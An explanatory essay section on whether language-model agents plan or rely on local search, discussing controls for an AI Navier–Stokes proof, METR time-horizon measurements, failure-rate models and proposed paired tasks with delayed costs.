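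Still, the proposals must have been good, because no feasible number of random proof steps would produce a result like this. The Euler solution also needed only about a hundredth as many agents. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. But some of the quality may have come from earlier mathematics, because the agents could search their copy of the internet. Seeing how to extend a known idea this far would be impressive, but it could come from planning or from a very good learned sense of which ideas go together.

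The published account reports no comparison run with a different model, a smaller group or agents that couldn't communicate, so readers can't tell from it how much parallel attempts, checking and individual proposals each contributed.

### Controls that would show what did the work

Three comparisons would help to attribute a system's success:

| Control | What it measures | Version for Navier–Stokes |
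|---|---|---|
| The same model without the scaffold | What the organisation of the search adds | Single agents that work alone, with the same tools and prompts |
| The same scaffold with a weaker model | How much depends on the quality of proposals | GPT-6 Astra in the same groups |
| Random proposals at equal computing cost | What attempts and checking achieve without the model's knowledge | Random legal proof steps, with Lean as the checker |

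In the first comparison, the lone agents have to make independent attempts until they have used as many tokens as the full system. A single attempt would use a tiny fraction of those tokens, so the comparison would not separate the benefit of the scaffold from that of extra computing. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) reports similar comparisons on a set of programming problems. The best score for a single attempt was 41.4%. With 200 repeated samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 60.6% of problems. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote a range of different plans and then turned them into 200 programs, the figure rose to 77.0%. About half of the gain therefore came from more attempts and the rest from making the attempts more varied.

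*CodeEvolve* (2025) ran the second comparison by changing the model inside an evolutionary scaffold on a circle-packing problem. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's best reported result. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B did so only after 50 more rounds, so extra attempts made up for weaker proposals on that problem. If GPT-6 Astra also found the Navier–Stokes proof after a longer run, the scaffold and the amount of computing would deserve more of the credit. If it never came close, the new model's proposals would deserve more.

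Testing random proposals is most informative on small problems such as the 24 Game, where a search without a language model solved every problem. On Navier–Stokes, random proposals would certainly fail, and their failure would confirm only that the model contributed something.

A full set of repeats would be expensive. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Starting with the Euler problem would be much cheaper, but the comparison would be useful only if the models hadn't seen the published solutions.

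If the proof needed both a strong model and thousands of cooperating agents, removing either would make the system fail, so these controls could make each seem responsible for the whole success. They also would not show whether the model plans, because even an agent that found the proof alone could have done so by local search in its reasoning trace. The value-backup test would test planning more directly. An experimenter could falsely tell some agents that the final estimate in their approach is known to fail, while leaving the problem and the early steps unchanged. An agent that plans should abandon the approach at once.

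## What success on long tasks shows

AI agents now finish some software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many people see this as the best evidence that language models plan. They argue that long tasks involve early choices that only make sense in view of a distant goal, and that an agent making one plausible local move after another should get those choices wrong. On this view, models must be planning because they complete longer and longer tasks.

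Success on long tasks shows planning only if local search would fail on those tasks. A task can be long without containing any choice that local search would get wrong.

### How long the tasks are

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve for the probability of success:

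*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the task's difficulty. The agent typically finishes several times faster than a person.

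*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days. The pace increased to a doubling roughly every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and doesn't take the central estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

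The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced its set of 228 tasks, 31 took a person at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

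*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continue to improve quickly on tasks where a program can check success, but do worse on tasks where success takes judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 much higher than models from a year earlier.

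The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

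Success on everyday work inside AI companies is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents do the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with a horizon 133 times shorter, about 12 minutes, from OpenAI's internal data. This comparison is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If one task in five cannot be completed as set, no agent can exceed 80% success at any task length.

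Models complete longer tasks than they used to, and this trend is much better established than any particular estimate of how long a task they can complete. It is less clear that these tasks require planning.

### Whether long tasks need foresight

Many long tasks can be split into short ones. METR tries to exclude the obvious cases. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, "where each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

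Such a task is hard to share among many workers, but an agent can still do it one step at a time. It changes something, runs the program, reads the error message and changes something else. Local search with a memory is close to ideal for this. The agent needs to remember its earlier attempts well, but it doesn't have to foresee the next problem because it can find it by running the program.

An online booking system has at least one early choice that can cause a problem later that nobody can undo. A programmer can store each appointment as a bare clock time, such as 15:00, or include the time zone. Both work at first, but once customers start booking from abroad, the bookings stored without a time zone may not contain enough information to work out which one each customer meant.

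Even here, an agent could choose well without looking ahead. Experienced programmers routinely store time zones, and a model trained on their code may do so out of habit. If the project takes a day and has no real customers, an agent that left out time zones can also add them in a few minutes when a test fails. Local search fails at an early choice only if the bad option looks good at the time, is hard to reverse, and isn't one the agent has learned to avoid by habit. We can't tell from a task's length how many such choices it contains.

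The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many decisions a model makes. METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would develop bit by bit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it writes no reasoning. The model may therefore complete a task that takes a person half an hour without writing out any reasoning.

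Some evidence suggests that agents depend heavily on frequent feedback. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback loops, or where they had to look for relevant information. We would expect this from local search, but reinforcement learning could also explain it. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, so a model that planned well only in the kinds of task it had trained on would show the same pattern.

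The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for planning in this respect, because the agent has no automatic test of whether a client would accept the work. But the agent can review its output and improve the worst part, as a local search does.

### How failures add up

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human time. If that failure rate is λ, the probability of surviving to the end of a task of length *t* is

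*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

The half-life is the length at which this equals one half, which gives *h* = ln 2/λ. Substituting for λ gives

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The success rate therefore halves each time task length increases by one half-life. An agent with a 12-hour half-life completes 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which 2^(−*t*/*h*) equals 0.8. This gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*, which is just under four hours for this agent. Its 99% horizon is only about ten minutes.

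Under this model, halving the failure rate is enough to double the horizon. The model also makes sudden improvements less surprising. If the Remote Labor Index projects were all equally hard, going from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean cutting the failure rate to about a quarter. An agent could do that by making fewer slips, without looking further ahead.

It could also do so by correcting more of its slips. If an agent makes a fatal error on 1% of steps, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps are fatal and its chance rises to 90%:

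| Share of errors that the agent repairs | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a newer model and found that the newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

Recovery can be entirely local. An agent that runs its tests after every change and undoes any change that breaks them will repair many errors without considering where its choices lead. But an agent can't recover from an error it can't undo. If one of the 100 steps is an irreversible choice that the agent gets right half the time, it has only a 45% chance of success even if it repairs nine in ten of its other errors.

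### Whether the failure rate is constant

The data don't fit a constant failure rate. A constant rate predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Later analysts fitted curves in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord now thinks the rate probably does fall. A falling rate might seem to show that agents settle into a task, or that they can finish it once they have made good early choices.

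Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves can't support this conclusion. A mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are of a hard kind with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are of an easy kind with a half-life of 16 hours. Its success rate on tasks of length *t* hours is

½ × 2^(−*t*) + ½ × 2^(−*t*/16)

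This gives a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, which is 4.5 times shorter. The agent's success rate falls by 20% from one-hour to two-hour tasks, but by only 14% from two-hour to three-hour tasks. Its failure rate stays constant within each task, though these totals alone could make it seem that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

GPT-5's success rate varies a lot between tasks of similar length. METR found that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all give the same result on only about 3% of them.

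Repeated runs can separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task. Zhao writes the probability of success on a task of length *t* as exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *Z* is the task's difficulty, *s* sets the time scale, and *k* is above 1 if the failure rate rises during a task and below 1 if it falls. The probability that two independent runs both succeed is exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), the same as for one run on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. If the failure rate is constant (*k* = 1), two runs should both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks.

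Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The main analysis suggested that the rate rises for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, but an analysis of only the tasks with measured human times suggested this for none of the ten.

Even the main result depends on the assumption that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the result of the last. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version were identical to the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, going from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about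 half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

These experiments used two fairly small open models and one artificial task, so they don't show how large the effect is in METR's tasks. But they do show that a long task can be harder from the start, which can produce the same end-of-task scores as a failure rate that rises during the task.

Even if we knew how the failure rate changes during a task, we couldn't tell whether the model plans or searches locally. A planner that makes occasional random slips would have a constant failure rate, and so would a local searcher that sometimes makes a fatal move. A falling rate could come from good early planning or from steadily collecting useful information about the task. We would expect a rising rate if short-sighted choices caused problems later, but a planner that lost track of its growing notes would also fail more often towards the end.

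### Carrying out a plan that is already known

An agent can fail at a long task even when it is given the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) separated execution from planning by giving models both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The models had to look up numbers in a supplied dictionary and keep a running total, which required no decisions.

Larger models kept this up for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This is partly because small differences in accuracy per step add up over a long task.

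Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes, as though they were continuing a pattern. Larger models had the same problem, but models that wrote out their reasoning were much less affected. Written reasoning can therefore help a model complete longer tasks by keeping it from copying its errors, even if the model isn't planning.

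Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles where the model must put a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. They measured difficulty by the number of swaps in the shortest solution. Accuracy fell to 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30.

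Guo and colleagues fit an error rate for GPT-4o that starts at 2% per step and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each further step. At a constant 2%, the model would have an even chance of completing about 35 steps, but the increase shortens that to 22. They think the error rate rises because attention becomes less able to pick out the current state as the trace grows.

On their own, the models solved 17–42% of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, and they solved 76–94% with a program that found the whole solution by exhaustive search. Because the program did the whole search, the comparison doesn't isolate the difficulty of keeping track of the list. A program that only updated the list after each swap would test that difficulty better.

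These puzzles require little search, however. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the list one swap closer to the target. To turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, for example, an agent can swap the 3 with the 1 and then with the 2. An agent that followed this rule, never looked past the next swap and kept perfect track of the list would solve every puzzle in the fewest possible swaps. Many of the failures were tracking mistakes, such as putting items in the wrong places or applying a swap incorrectly.

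Guo and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the models' architecture, partly because training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions improved its accuracy by less than one point. That is quite weak evidence for a general limit, since the result comes from one small model and the newest model in the study is Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem, which shows that a model can keep track of a state for far more than 31 steps on some tasks.

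Both studies weaken the case for using performance on long tasks to judge whether a model plans. A model could succeed without any foresight if it executes familiar steps very reliably, and losing count could make even a model with excellent foresight fail.

### Plans written to files

Coding agents often write a plan or to-do list to a file, then tick off items as they work. Such a file can help an agent in several ways, only some of which involve comparing possible futures, so using one doesn't by itself show that the agent is planning.

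The file works as memory, so an agent that reads "database finished, login page next" doesn't have to work out where it is from hours of earlier text. The agent can also use the file to start again with less earlier text to read. When Zhao gave a model the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its errors fell back to the level of a short task. A reliable note of finished work might help in a similar way, though an incorrect note would carry the error forward.

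The order of the items may also come from learned patterns. Most plans for a web application start with the database and end with testing, and a model can reproduce that order without working out the consequences of a different one. It can follow the recipe for stacking blocks in the same way.

A researcher could test whether the agent uses the plan file by swapping two items that could go in either order. If the agent swaps its actions too, the file is guiding its behaviour, but if it carries on as before, the plan has little effect on what it does. In the button-pressing game, a model calculated the best choice and then usually pressed something else, which is a good reason not to assume that agents follow their own plans.

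An agent can follow a plan that it didn't arrive at by planning. To test how the agent wrote the plan, a researcher would have to change a distant consequence before the agent starts writing and see whether the plan's early items change.

### Staying on track over a long argument

People also disagree about whether local search could keep a long argument coherent. The inferential distance between a question and its answer is the number of reasoning steps that separate them. Those who think that models plan argue that when this distance is large, almost all sequences of plausible steps miss the answer. They conclude that a model that regularly reaches the answer must have some representation of where its reasoning is heading.

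People who favour local search reply that the model only needs to detect, a little better than chance, whether a step has brought it closer to the goal. Suppose someone walking along a line steps towards the goal 55% of the time and away from it 45% of the time. After 1,000 steps, they will be about 100 steps closer, give or take 30 or so, without having had to see the goal or choose a route.

The comparison favors local search, because a walker on a line can undo any step with the next one. In a proof or a large program, a wrong step can make many further mistakes possible and may be hard to undo. Sinha and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's own errors can make it more likely to err again.

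The disagreement is mostly about how a model estimates its progress. It could use outside feedback, such as a program passing more of its tests or a proof assistant accepting a lemma. It could use a learned estimate of which intermediate results tend to be useful, like the position scores of a chess network. Or it could predict during the task what each step would make possible, which is planning.

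Hiding the tests from an agent until the end of a task would remove the outside source of guidance. If the agent's success rate collapsed, the tests had been guiding it. If it did just as well, the guidance must come from the model, though it could still be either lookahead or a learned sense of which step to take next.

### Tasks that differ only in a delayed cost

A test could better distinguish planning from local search by using pairs of tasks that take equally long and look the same at the start, but differ in whether an early, irreversible choice causes problems later.

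For example, an agent might have to build a booking system using one of two invented storage programs, Varn and Teld. Varn takes ten minutes to set up and Teld takes an hour. Once the agent has stored the first bookings, the scaffold prevents it from switching programs. Both programs pass every test for the next several hours.

The two versions of the task differ only in the final stage. In one, the agent must list the bookings for each day, which either program can do. In the other, the agent must show the bookings as they stood on an earlier date, which Varn can't do because it overwrites old records. Both final stages take the same amount of time with Teld. The agent receives the full instructions and both manuals at the start.

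These invented results show what different kinds of agent might do:

| Agent | Chooses Varn when it is harmless | Chooses Varn when it has a late cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compares where the two choices lead | 90% | 10% |
| Takes whichever option is quicker now | 90% | 90% |
| Always picks the more elaborate option | 10% | 10% |

If researchers ran only the version where the harm comes late, the agent with the cautious habit would look exactly like the planner. The harmless version shows the difference because, of the two, only the planner saves 50 minutes there.

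The test must use new program names, so that the agent can't rely on what programmers usually choose. Researchers should switch which program has the drawback, in case the agent favors one name. They should also ask another copy of the same model whether Varn can recover old bookings. If the copy answers that Varn can't, but the agent chooses Varn anyway, the agent had the information and didn't use it.

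The conflict must not be too easy to spot, either. If the manual says "Varn cannot show old bookings" and the instructions ask for old bookings, an agent could avoid Varn by matching two phrases. A better test would make the problem follow from several separate rules, so that the agent has to work through what would happen. Varying the number of rules would show how far ahead the agent can reason.

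A small change would also test for rational inference. Suppose that choosing Varn saves 50 minutes at the start but adds 200 minutes of work if the client later asks for old bookings. The expected extra work is 200 minutes times the probability of that request, so Varn is the better choice only if the probability is below 25%. Researchers could tell the agent that the probability is 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and see whether its choice changes near 25%. An agent that avoids Varn whenever a risk is mentioned would be looking ahead without considering how likely the risk is.

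Zhao's paired arithmetic tasks partly match this design. Both tasks in a pair have the same early steps, so any difference on those steps must come from the rest of the task. But the two tasks differ in length, and the model never has to choose between options. The star graphs used to test latent planning do require a choice, and naming a different target changes the correct first step without changing the links. However, they are small puzzles that a model can solve in seconds.

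Agent benchmarks could adopt part of this method with fairly little effort. Zhao recommends that they record whether a run is still correct at preset checkpoints, as well as whether it succeeds at the end. In tasks where a bad irreversible choice causes problems only later, the most useful checkpoint is right after the choice, when every test still passes and the agent has had no feedback about whether it chose well.
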